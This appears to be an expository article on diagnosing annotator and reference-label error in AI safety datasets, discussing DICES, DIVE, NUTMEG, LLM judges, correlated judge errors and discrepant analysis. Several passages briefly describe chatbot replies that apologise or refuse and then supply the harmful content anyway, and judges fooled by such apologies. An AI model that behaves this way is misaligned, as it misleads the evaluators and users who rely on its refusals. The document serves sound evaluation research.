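This method has no gold labels, so it can find a pattern but can't show whether the pattern is an error. It also doesn't edit the replies to test a feature's effect, and Movva and colleagues caution that the features they found may not cause the preferences. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. They more likely lost because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked than because annotators objected to it, since most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

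For individual annotators, Movva and colleagues have a better way to cope with small samples. They assume that annotator *a*'s weight on feature *j* comes from a bell curve around the average for everyone:

βⱼₐ ~ N(βⱼ, τⱼ²)

When a person's choices are predicted from only a few labels, their weight stays close to the average unless the labels give good reason to move it. A larger τⱼ means that people differ more in the weight they give a feature. In Community Alignment, τⱼ was largest, at 0.42, for the preference for paragraphs over bullet points, and no other feature exceeded 0.22. An estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists. On held-out conversations, learning each person's weight from 16 conversations raised the AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but this kind of evidence is missing for the individual DICES raters.

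### When the remainder isn't random

The basic procedure treats any disagreement that the features leave unexplained as noise, which is a mistake if a feature is missing. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, divide prediction error into two parts. A better model could remove one part using the same features, while the other is noise relative to those features and can be reduced only by adding new ones. They define a model's completeness as

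(error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − smallest error possible with these features)

By this measure, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, but the best of the tested models of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. A model can be 100% complete and still leave a large systematic error, because completeness depends on which features the analyst recorded.

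Annotator B shows how this can happen. Suppose B's 150 refusals are all short, as are 150 of the other safe replies, and the analyst has recorded only length. The best model then predicts that B will disagree with the reference on a third of short safe replies and on nothing else. The table uses the same squared-error score as before, and the naive guess comes from the model that uses only the reference label.

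| Features recorded | Smallest possible error for B | Completeness of the length model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.067 | 100% |
| Length and refusal | 0.033 | 38% |
| Length, refusal and whatever separates the 100 refusals B flags from the other 50 | 0 | 24% |

The length model makes the same predictions in every row. It looks as good as possible in the first row, but none of the remaining error there is random, because B would make the same 100 errors again. An analyst might mistake that error for random error.

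Repeated labels can reveal a systematic error even when the analyst hasn't identified its cause. Annotator B labeled the same refusals twice and marked the same two-thirds unsafe both times. If B's errors were random, each refusal would have a two-thirds chance of being marked unsafe on each pass, and the two passes would agree on about (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of refusals. Because they agree on all of them, something stable must determine which refusals B flags.

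When items lack repeated labels, an analyst can train a flexible model on the full text and see whether it predicts the labels better than the named features. In Movva and colleagues' study, the features averaged an AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. An analyst who treated everything the features missed as noise would have discarded about a third of the signal the reward model found.

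That comparison gives only a minimum for what the features miss. Fudenberg and colleagues find the smallest possible error by looking up the best prediction for each combination of features, which requires many examples of each combination. With hundreds of concepts as features, nearly every text has a unique combination, so the analyst must use a flexible model instead, and that model may also miss patterns. A model given only the text will also miss any pattern that depends on who the annotator is.

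## Features of the annotator that explain disagreement

Some disagreement depends on who is labelling. An annotator's age, politics, training and way of using a rating scale may each predict when their labels depart from the reference. Researchers have mostly studied demographic groups, because people can report their age, gender and ethnicity in a short survey.

### The design of DICES

The 350 conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied belong to a larger dataset, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) built it from 1,340 conversations in a collection where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

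| Part | Conversations | Raters | Labels per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 | 173, in the US and India | 60 to 70 |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123, all in the US | 123 |

DICES gives a far more precise picture of how raters' opinions divide than most annotation projects, which collect three to five labels per item. DICES-350 was designed to have equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories.

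Raters answered 16 questions about specific harms (24 in the larger part), and a rule labelled the conversation "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them. Under this rule, even a low rate of random mistakes biases a rater's labels towards "unsafe". A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions, at random, would mark about 15% of entirely safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶), so some of a rater's apparent strictness may be carelessness.

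Even so, the crowd was more lenient than the experts. In DICES-350, the majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Oesterling and colleagues' one-sided rules were therefore poorly suited to the more common disagreement.

Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The 43,050 labels that Oesterling and colleagues studied seem to include those raters' labels. If so, some of the rules Oesterling and colleagues found may describe people who weren't paying attention.

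### Separating raters from conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 labels from both parts of DICES, without the flagged raters. They used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation a term of its own:

scoreᵢⱼ = conversationᵢ + raterⱼ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + residualᵢⱼ

The first two terms correspond to the item and rater terms in the earlier variance equation. Each x is a fact such as the rater's age band, and its β is that fact's effect on the score. The label is "safe" if the hidden score is below the lower threshold, "unsafe" if it is above the upper one, and "unsure" if it is in between. In one fitted model, the thresholds are 1.11 and 1.36, and the residual has a standard deviation of 1. When every term except the residual is zero, the rater says "unsafe" about 9% of the time. A rater whose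 own term is 1 would label the same conversation "unsafe" 36% of the time.

Homan and colleagues began with only the rater and conversation terms. They then added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection, and finally let the effect of race vary with the other characteristics. The last column of the table below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Variance explained by all terms | By demographics and phase | Left to rater and conversation terms |
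|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and conversations only | 0.588 | 0 | 0.588 |
| With demographics and phase | 0.604 | 0.281 | 0.323 |
| With race interacting with the rest | 0.604 | 0.297 | 0.307 |

Demographics and phase account for 28% of the variance in the second model, but the total explained rises by only 1.6 percentage points. Each rater's term already includes the effect of everything constant about that person, including age and ethnicity. Adding age to the model moves part of each rater's term into an age coefficient and leaves the predictions almost unchanged. Most of the 28% is therefore variation that the first model had already captured in its rater terms.

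Demographics account for only part of the 28%. The third phase of collection used different conversations, so the phase coefficient also absorbs differences in content that the conversation terms previously captured. The paper gives no separate figure for demographics.

Phase also makes the race estimates hard to interpret. Black raters' scores were 0.19 lower than White raters' in the first phase and 0.53 higher in the second, with other characteristics held fixed. Both phases belong to DICES-990, which had only 11 Black raters, so a few individuals could have produced the reversal. The finding on education is similarly uncertain. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71. There is stronger evidence that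 younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

The first two models may have been fitted to different sets of labels. About 17% of raters (44 people) gave no race, and regression software commonly drops rows with missing values. The paper's measure of predictive fit suggests that this happened. The measure is a sum over labels, where closer to zero is better, and it improved by 16%, from −56,412 to −47,374, when demographics were added. That is far more than a 1.6-point rise in explained variance would suggest. If the second model left out the 44 raters, the average per label would be about −0.56 in both models, and nearly all of the improvement would come from summing fewer labels. Homan and colleagues don't give row counts for each model, so the 1.6-point rise is uncertain too.

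Letting race interact with the other characteristics improved the same measure by only 25 in total across tens of thousands of labels. Homan and colleagues accept that the two versions predict about equally well, but prefer the more complex one because it gives more detail.

About 40% of the variance is residual, and not all of it is random. No rater labelled the same conversation twice, so the residual combines random error with individual raters' strictness about particular content, such as annotator B's strictness about refusals.

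### How much demographics explain

Studies that compare group averages usually find differences. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, and measured their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts with anti-Black content as less offensive (r = −0.51), and their scores accounted for about a quarter of the variance between annotators. Black annotators rated the same posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than White annotators, but because only 13% of the sample was Black, this difference accounts for about 1% of the variance. Ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly by the annotator's race.

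These correlations use each person's average over five posts, which removes much of the random error, so single labels would be harder to predict. The direction of the effect also depended on the content. People with higher scores for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). These two tendencies would partly cancel out in a single severity score per annotator.

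*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset built to study the same question for AI-generated images. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, which crossed two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. Each rater judged about 50 of 1,000 images alongside the prompts that had produced them. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, women gave a higher score than men with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. The dataset has about 32,000 responses, so all three differences are statistically significant, even the last, which is negligible. The gaps between groups narrowed when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image.

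Raters in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Reliability across all raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The most cohesive group, Black raters from Generation Z, agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with outsiders. If their agreement with outsiders was close to 0.24, their agreement with one another was only about 0.33.

Small differences between people can still change decisions on borderline items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated evaluations with five raters per image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else marked safe. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier annotators. In DIVE, 53% of images had two to four "unsafe" votes out of six, compared with 17%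 in the collection they came from.

Demographics are much worse at predicting how individuals label. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the toxicity labels of 5,002 annotators, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between groups, keeping group sizes the same. The model predicted labels no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women, the F1 score was 62.2% without group layers, 62.3% with real groups and 62.4% with shuffled groups. The fallacy in the title is assuming that an individual behaves like the average of their group.

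That test, like the multilevel model, measures what demographics add when each person's own labels are already in the model. Demographics should be most useful for new annotators, who have no labels yet. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including DICES-350. For annotators in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions, but adding an ID number improved them much more, and demographics added nothing to the ID. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The gain for annotators in the training data came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so their profile worked as an ID number.

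The two sets of results are compatible because an average over hundreds of people can show a reliable difference that does little to predict one person's next label. Given a random woman and a random man from DIVE, guessing that the woman gave the higher score would beat a coin toss by about five percentage points. Group data can help a developer decide whom to recruit, but an analyst needs a particular annotator's own labels to find out whether that annotator has a systematic error. Demographics may matter more when the content is about the group in question, but neither prediction study isolated that case.

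### Rating scales

Some differences between annotators come from how they use the scale. Two people may agree about how harmful a reply is, but one saves the top scores for the worst cases and the other uses them freely. If the analyst converts every score of 3 or more to "unsafe", the two will produce different labels from the same opinion.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, looked for such response styles in DIVE, where scores run from 0 to 4. For each group and each score *s*, they calculated

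P(reference label is "unsafe" | group's score is s)

If each step up the scale means more harm, this probability should rise with every step. They also measured how well each group separated unsafe images from safe ones overall. With policy-trained raters as the reference, East Asian and Latinx raters separated the two about as well as everyone else, but their scores ranked lowest on the step-by-step measure. For East Asian raters, the probability didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, so the reference doesn't support treating small differences in those scores as differences in harm.

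When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead, Black raters came last on both measures. The choice of reference therefore affects which group looks least reliable. Mishra and colleagues say their measures are not meant for excluding groups.

### Attention

Researchers try to remove careless annotators before they study the rest, usually with attention checks, which are items with an obvious or stated answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks in every bundle of 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed two. This rule catches only severe inattention, since someone who misses each check with 50% probability still passes half the time. Annotator A, who slips on 10% of items, would pass 97% of the time, and annotator B would always pass because B reads everything.

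Many projects remove annotators who disagree too much with their colleagues. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which collected labels for German comments on TikTok, excluded two annotators. The first failed the attention checks. The second passed them but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. This person may have misunderstood the question or held an unusual view, and a low kappa is consistent with either.

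Filtering on agreement can also make the remaining data look better than it is. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) removed raters who disagreed with the majority on more than 60% of tasks, along with those who failed other checks, and then discarded questionnaires with low agreement. Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but it would have risen whether the discarded labels reflected carelessness or sincere disagreement.

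DIVE's attention checks were harmless images, so anyone could pass by marking everything harmless. DIVE therefore also flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 tasks. This rule catches raters who click through carelessly, but also those who honestly see little harm. Reviewers then read the flagged raters' comments and checked their timing before deciding whom to keep, which is slow but uses evidence other than the ratings themselves.

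Annotators can now also use a chatbot to do their work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality or performance checks. The grounds for removal included suspected use of AI to write responses. If several annotators consult the same language model, they will share its errors, and their demographic details won't help explain the labels.

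### One true label for each group

NUTMEG, the model by Ivey and colleagues, tries to separate carelessness from group differences without removing anyone. It extends MACE, in which an annotator either gives the item's one true label or guesses. NUTMEG allows each group its own true label, and assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. Each item *i* has a true label Tᵢₖ for each group *k*. Before seeing the data, the model treats every possible label as equally likely.
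2. Annotator *j* tries with probability θⱼ, and then gives the true label of their own group.
3. Otherwise the annotator guesses, as in MACE.

The fitting procedure estimates the group labels and each annotator's θ together. Suppose three annotators from a large group mark a reply "safe" and two from a small group mark it "unsafe". Each annotator tries 80% of the time and otherwise picks a label at random, so each gives their group's correct label with probability 0.9. If the reply has a single true label, "safe" is nine times as likely as "unsafe", and each dissenter has a 91% chance of having guessed. If each group has its own true label, the small group's label is "unsafe" with 99% probability, and the chance that each of its two members guessed falls to 12%.

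Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in the smaller group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often annotators guessed. NUTMEG's estimates of θ had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This is close to a best case, because the simulated annotators behave exactly as NUTMEG assumes. Members of a real group don't all share one opinion, as the low agreement within DIVE's groups shows.

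Recovering a small group's true labels takes many labels per item. When the smaller group made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its true labels with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, Ivey and colleagues found that matching this accuracy would take more than 15. With 15 labels per item, a group that small would provide only 1.5 of them on average, and about 21% of items (0.9¹⁵) would have none from it. A single label is also weak evidence of a group's view. In the example above, if only one member of the small group had labelled the reply, NUTMEG would give a 90% probability that the group's true label was "unsafe", even though that person may have made a mistake. This probably helps explain why, in the simulations, the model overestimated disagreement between groups that rarely disagreed.

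Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, then measured how closely the predictions matched each group's spread of labels among annotators who weren't in the training data. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels worked better than a majority vote, MACE or the raw labels. For offensiveness, which is closer to safety, there was no significant difference, and they suggest that the groups did not differ systematically. They had also converted five-point ratings into two labels, so some of what the model treats as a group's opinion could be that group's response style.

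*Beyond Demographics* used politeness ratings from the same source and found that demographics did not help predict new annotators' labels. But it predicted each person's label, whereas NUTMEG's classifiers predicted the distribution of labels across a whole group.

NUTMEG can't show whether a group's label is right. Suppose everyone who trained in March learned, like annotator B, that refusals are unsafe. If annotators were grouped by month of training, NUTMEG would estimate "unsafe" as the March group's true label for refusals and rate its members as careful. That would help a developer discover the training problem, but training a model on the group's labels would preserve the mistake.

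### When a group difference is an error

Whether a group difference is an error depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Sap and colleagues asked for personal perceptions, and the DIVE raters said how harmful they found each image. Under such descriptive labelling, a difference between groups shows that their opinions differ. DICES is harder to classify. Its questions ask whether a reply contains specific harms, as a policy would, but the dataset is meant to record a range of views, and its crowd labels are called "platinum" while its expert labels are called "gold". The 34% disagreement between the crowd and the experts could reflect the crowd's errors or a difference in outlook.

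If a clear policy gives only one right answer, two groups that consistently label the same item differently can't both be correct, but the smaller group isn't necessarily the one that's wrong. Homan and colleagues report that the conversations on which South Asian women disagreed most with other raters included some where the women may have lacked the cultural context. They also mention coded racist language, which looks innocent to people who don't know the code. Under a policy against racist content, missing context would make the smaller group wrong in the first case and the majority wrong in the second. A regression could give the same group coefficient in both cases.

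Written comments can help tell such cases apart. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues read 5,372 comments from DIVE raters and found that some saw harm in distorted faces or in images that didn't match the prompt. Under a policy limited to violence, sexual content and bias, marking an image unsafe because it was badly drawn would be an operational failure. But DIVE raters were judging how harmful they found the image, so a rater disturbed by a distorted face answered correctly. A third of the raters left no comments. For them, an analyst could clarify the rule and ask both groups to label the items again. If the gap closes, the original wording probably caused it. If it remains, the analyst can ask each group which part of the rule it relied on.

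Developers have good reasons to enforce one standard. A chatbot must either answer a request or decline it, and nobody can check that decision against a rule that changes with the annotator. If every group's view counted as correct, hiring a different team would change the policy without anyone deciding to. A group label would also misrepresent many of the group's members, given how much they disagree with one another.

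The argument for preserving group views is that a single standard also reflects somebody's view. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, report that existing ways of combining safety labels erase differences between intersecting groups without removing the contradictions in the data. A minority that recognises a harm will lose every majority vote about it, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't change that.

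Developers can do both at different stages. Mishra and colleagues suggest using ratings from diverse groups to check and improve the guidelines that trained raters follow. A developer could collect opinions while writing the policy, decide which to adopt, and then ask annotators to apply the result. Group differences in the opinions would show whom a draft rule fails to protect, while differences in applying the finished rule would point to errors or to gaps in its wording. The developer would need to keep each annotator's labels, because a majority vote doesn't show who disagreed.

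## What happens when the reference is biased

The basic procedure counts every mismatch with the reference as an annotator error. When the reference contains errors, a mismatch may mean that the reference label is wrong, and a match may mean that both labels are wrong.

### The disagreement formula

With two labels there is only one way to be wrong about an item, so an annotator and a reference that are both wrong will agree. They disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. Let *e* be the share of items the annotator gets wrong, *r* the share the reference gets wrong, and *b* the share they both get wrong. The annotator alone is wrong on e − b of the items and the reference alone on r − b, which gives

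disagreement = (e − b) + (r − b) = e + r − 2b

Disagreement with the reference equals the annotator's error rate, *e*, plus *r* − 2*b*, where *r* is the reference's error rate and *b* is the share of items both get wrong. If the reference is perfect, *r* and *b* are zero and disagreement equals the annotator's error rate. If the annotator also makes more than half of the reference's errors, *b* is more than half of *r* and disagreement understates the annotator's error rate. If their errors are unrelated, *b* is only *e* × *r*, and disagreement overstates the error rate of any annotator who beats chance. For example, if the annotator and the reference each have a 10% error rate and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of items.

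Even if we know the reference's error rate, we can't work out the annotator's from how often the two disagree. If the reference is wrong on 10% of items and the annotator disagrees with it on 10%, the annotator's true error rate could be anything from 0% to 20%. It is 0% if the annotator is right in every disagreement, and 20% if the annotator is wrong in every disagreement and also repeats all the reference's errors.

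Rankings can also reverse. Against the same reference, an annotator who is wrong on 12% of items, including eight of the reference's ten points of error, disagrees on 6%. An annotator who is wrong on only 5%, and shares half a point, disagrees on 14%. (With three or more labels, two wrong sources can also disagree with each other, so the formula gives a minimum.)

### Annotators A and B with a biased reference

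In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, comparison with an accurate reference showed that annotator A's errors were random and that annotator B systematically mislabeled refusals, marking 100 of the 150 unsafe. Now suppose the reference marks the same 100 refusals unsafe, perhaps because it is a majority vote of people who had the same training as B.

B now matches the reference on every reply. Of the 100 mislabelled refusals, A labels about 90 correctly, and so disagrees with the reference, and makes errors that match the reference on the other ten or so. A also disagrees with the reference on about five of the remaining 50 refusals and about 85 of the 850 other replies.

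| Annotator | True error rate | Disagreement overall | On refusals | On other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 18% | 63% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone who makes no errors | 0% | 10% | 67% | 0% |

The basic procedure would classify A as systematically biased, because A's disagreements with the reference depend strongly on whether the reply is a refusal. A flawless annotator compared with this biased reference would show the same pattern that B showed against the accurate one. Testing the pattern on held-out replies wouldn't help, since the reference contains the same errors there, and a larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion more statistically significant. A developer who acted on the result would retrain A to mark refusals unsafe.

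Oesterling and colleagues' method looks for "unsafe" rules that an annotator follows and the reference doesn't. It would find nothing wrong with B, because the rule about refusals would appear in both models and so wouldn't show up as a difference.

### Majorities and experts

A reference label set by majority vote depends on which raters are on the panel. For one conversation in DICES, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters chose "unsafe". The majority label from five randomly drawn White raters would be "unsafe" about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five randomly drawn Black raters. In a large panel drawn from these two groups, the majority label changes from "safe" to "unsafe" once Black raters make up more than about 41% of the panel.

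The reference label then determines which group appears to make more errors. If the reference is "safe", 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters count as wrong. If it is "unsafe", the figures are 30% and 64%. Across many such conversations, an analyst who tested ethnicity as a feature would find a group effect with either reference, but the direction would be reversed.

An expert reference has the same weakness and relies on fewer people. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed from one another in consistent directions. If any one of them had supplied the reference, the other two would have looked systematically biased.

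For some items, a careful rater may accept either label. Guerdan and colleagues treat these items as indeterminate, and no choice of voters or experts will produce a single right answer for them. In the earlier illustration of their model, 70% of raters find "safe" acceptable and 60% find "unsafe" acceptable. If the raters who accept either label pick "unsafe", the majority label is "unsafe", and an annotator who says "safe" is marked wrong for an answer that most raters accept.

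When an item has more than one acceptable label, disagreement measures how people choose between them. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are both acceptable for a fifth of a dataset, and the reference always labels those items "unsafe". An annotator who makes no errors but always labels them "safe" would disagree with the reference on 20% of the dataset. Those disagreements would look like systematic error because they would all fall on one recognisable kind of item.

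### Classifiers

A trained classifier gives the same label every time, but it can be consistently wrong. In the best-known example, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this pattern from human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, which suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading the tone.

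Suppose a classifier like this wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in African American English and 10% of other harmless posts. If it is the reference, an annotator who labels every post correctly would seem twice as lenient towards African American English. An annotator who makes the same errors on the dialect as the classifier would seem more reliable.

Different classifiers can also make the same annotator look biased in opposite directions. *CourtGuard* tests several classifiers on 850 replies. A majority of three human annotators marked 345 of the replies unsafe. WildGuard missed only 20 of the unsafe replies but flagged 78 of the 505 safe ones. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma caught only 12 of the unsafe replies. If the human labels are right, an accurate annotator would look somewhat lenient compared with WildGuard and extremely strict compared with ShieldGemma. Policy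 probably explains part of the difference, because the prompt for ShieldGemma covered four kinds of harm and the annotators' policy covered more.

### LLM judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that most of their 11 LLM judges preferred apologetic replies. That preference would bias a reference in the opposite direction from B. In one of their examples, a chatbot is asked to write tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered reply opens by apologising and saying that it cannot respond, then provides the tweets anyway. If a judge labelled such replies safe because of the apology, an annotator who read to the end would look too strict.

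Those results came from comparing a reply with an altered copy of itself, which exaggerates the effect. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare replies from two models, then altered all of one model's replies and measured how much that model's win rate changed.

| Change | Effect on win rates |
|---|---|
| Adding an apology | Rose by up to 15 percentage points; fell by 8 with one judge |
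| Swapping the order of the replies | Moved by up to 29 points |
| Adding a fake authoritative source | Fell by up to 8 points; never rose |
| Rewording at greater length | Moved by no more than about 2 points |
| Adding an offer of further help | Moved by no more than about 2 points |

The small effect of length is surprising, since people often assume that LLM judges prefer longer answers. Earlier tests usually lengthened answers by adding content, whereas this one kept the meaning the same. Bigger models weren't consistently more robust, and neither were judges that agreed more with people. The test had older models choose the safer of two replies, so the figures don't give the error rate of a current judge that labels replies one at a time.

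The results also show why *r* isn't fixed for a given judge. A judge that treats apologies as refusals may agree closely with people on one test set, but its error rate will rise when a new chatbot starts to apologise and then comply. Annotators who notice the compliance will then appear to have become less reliable.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges as the reference helps only if they make different errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and took the majority label as the reference.

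The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula that gave the worth of a judge's repeated verdicts also applies here, so nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

A panel with this correlation can't provide more information than about 2.6 independent votes, whatever its size. On two other language tasks and a test of preferences between replies, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. None of these tasks used safety labels, so the correlation on safety labels could be higher or lower.

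If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy or fitting a Dawid–Skene model recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

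Some of this correlation may come from the reference. If nine perfect judges were compared with a reference that was wrong on 5% of items, all nine would appear to be wrong on the same 5%, which is about the share that Kohli observed. A majority of 100 people is an unusually reliable reference, but a third of the items came from those that divided people most, where the majority could be narrow. But in half of the confusions on the 51 items, judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items, and this looks more like a bias the models share than scattered mistakes in the reference.

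Correlated errors are a particular problem when one model's labels serve as the reference for another's. Kohli's judges had an average error rate of about 32%. On a task with two labels, two judges with that error rate and an error correlation of 0.391 would both be wrong on about 19% of items. They would disagree on only about 27%, so using one as the reference would understate the other's error rate.

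### Reviewing only the disagreements

When a tool disagrees with a dataset's labels, its developers often ask people to review the disagreements, correct the dataset and test the tool again. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this discrepant analysis, and it favours the tool even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

Before the review, the tool's measured error is e + r − 2b. Perfect reviewers correct every label that only the dataset got wrong, which lowers the measured error to e − b. Nobody reviews the items that both the tool and the dataset got wrong, so the tool still gets credit for those. The dataset's remaining errors are the ones it shares with the tool, and any competitor that labels those items correctly is marked wrong.

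Suppose the tool and the dataset are each wrong on 10% of items, including 6% where both are wrong, and a competing tool makes no errors. The last column shows the results if the reviewers side with the tool on a quarter of the items where only the tool is wrong.

| | True error rate | Measured before review | After perfect review | After review that favours the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
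| Perfect competitor | 0% | 10% | 6% | 7% |

A perfect review cuts the dataset's error rate from 10% to 6%, but the tool still outscores a competitor that is always right.

*CourtGuard* used a procedure of this kind. Its tool has two language-model agents argue over whether a reply breaks a written policy, and a third decides. Where the tool disagreed with a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case and changed the label only if all three agreed with the tool's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The paper then rescored every tool on 1,785 items from eight benchmarks.

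| Tool | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra items counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds | 85.5% | 90.7% | 92 |
| CourtGuard with Llama-70B, two rounds | 85.5% | 88.9% | 60 |
| WildGuard | 84.0% | 87.9% | 70 |
| Vote among Llama-70B agents | 85.7% | 89.2% | 64 |

Before the review, the vote among Llama agents was slightly ahead of both versions of CourtGuard. Afterwards, the GPT-OSS version of CourtGuard led by 1.5 percentage points. Discrepant analysis would produce this kind of shift. But WildGuard had no part in the review and still gained 70 items, so many of the label changes were probably right, unless WildGuard and CourtGuard share errors.

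Many of the changes also weren't corrections. According to the paper's appendix, they often reflect differences between a benchmark's policy and the one the reviewers applied. ToxicChat, for instance, labels whether a conversation involves toxicity or an attempt to trick the chatbot. A conversation in which the chatbot refused or returned nothing can be toxic under that policy but safe if judged only on the chatbot's reply. Both labels can be correct, so the 14.44% isn't an estimate of ToxicChat's error rate.

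Reviewing only the replies on which the tool and the benchmark disagree would miss one kind of error. To save money, the tool skips the debate and labels a reply safe if the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. According to the appendix, some replies in HarmBench refuse and then provide the harmful material anyway. If the benchmark also labelled such a reply safe, the two labels would agree and no one would review it.

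### Accepting labels when models agree

Agreement between models can also determine what people review in a new dataset. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three models from different developers to relabel 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, creating a benchmark called GuardZoo. If all three models agreed on whether a conversation was safe and on which kinds of harm it contained, their label became final. This settled 20,133 conversations (62%), and trained annotators decided the other 12,327.

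The annotators had to pass an exam, and the researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations, then checked random samples of new work every day. These checks covered the human labels, and the paper describes no similar check of the labels the models had agreed on. An error rate of 1% among those would mean about 200 wrong labels. Kohli's 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts came from a different and probably harder task, so it isn't a reasonable estimate for GuardZoo, but it shows that unanimous labels still need to be checked.

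Sending the disputed conversations to people makes good use of their time, because errors are probably more common there, but it leaves the errors that all three models share, which are the hardest to notice later. Mo and colleagues used most of the data to train safety classifiers and held some back to test them. The accuracy of one classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, rose from 76% to 89% after training. Much of that gain probably came from learning GuardZoo's categories and policy, but a classifier would also score higher if it learned any mistakes that the three models made consistently.

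### When reviewers see the existing label

Reviewing every item removes the bias that comes from choosing what to review. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *ATBench* for 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Two reviewers checked each record and its labels, and a third settled any disputes. The reviewers changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels, four of them from "unsafe" to "safe". On the 497 unsafe records, they made many more changes to the detailed labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm.

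But the reviewers could see the existing labels, so they may have been anchored, or drawn towards agreeing with those labels. For a rough comparison, in a second study three other people labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch, and Li and colleagues compared the new labels with the audited ones.

| Type of label | Changed by the reviewers | Audited label differed from a fresh label |
|---|---|---|
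| Source of the risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Way the agent failed | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Resulting harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

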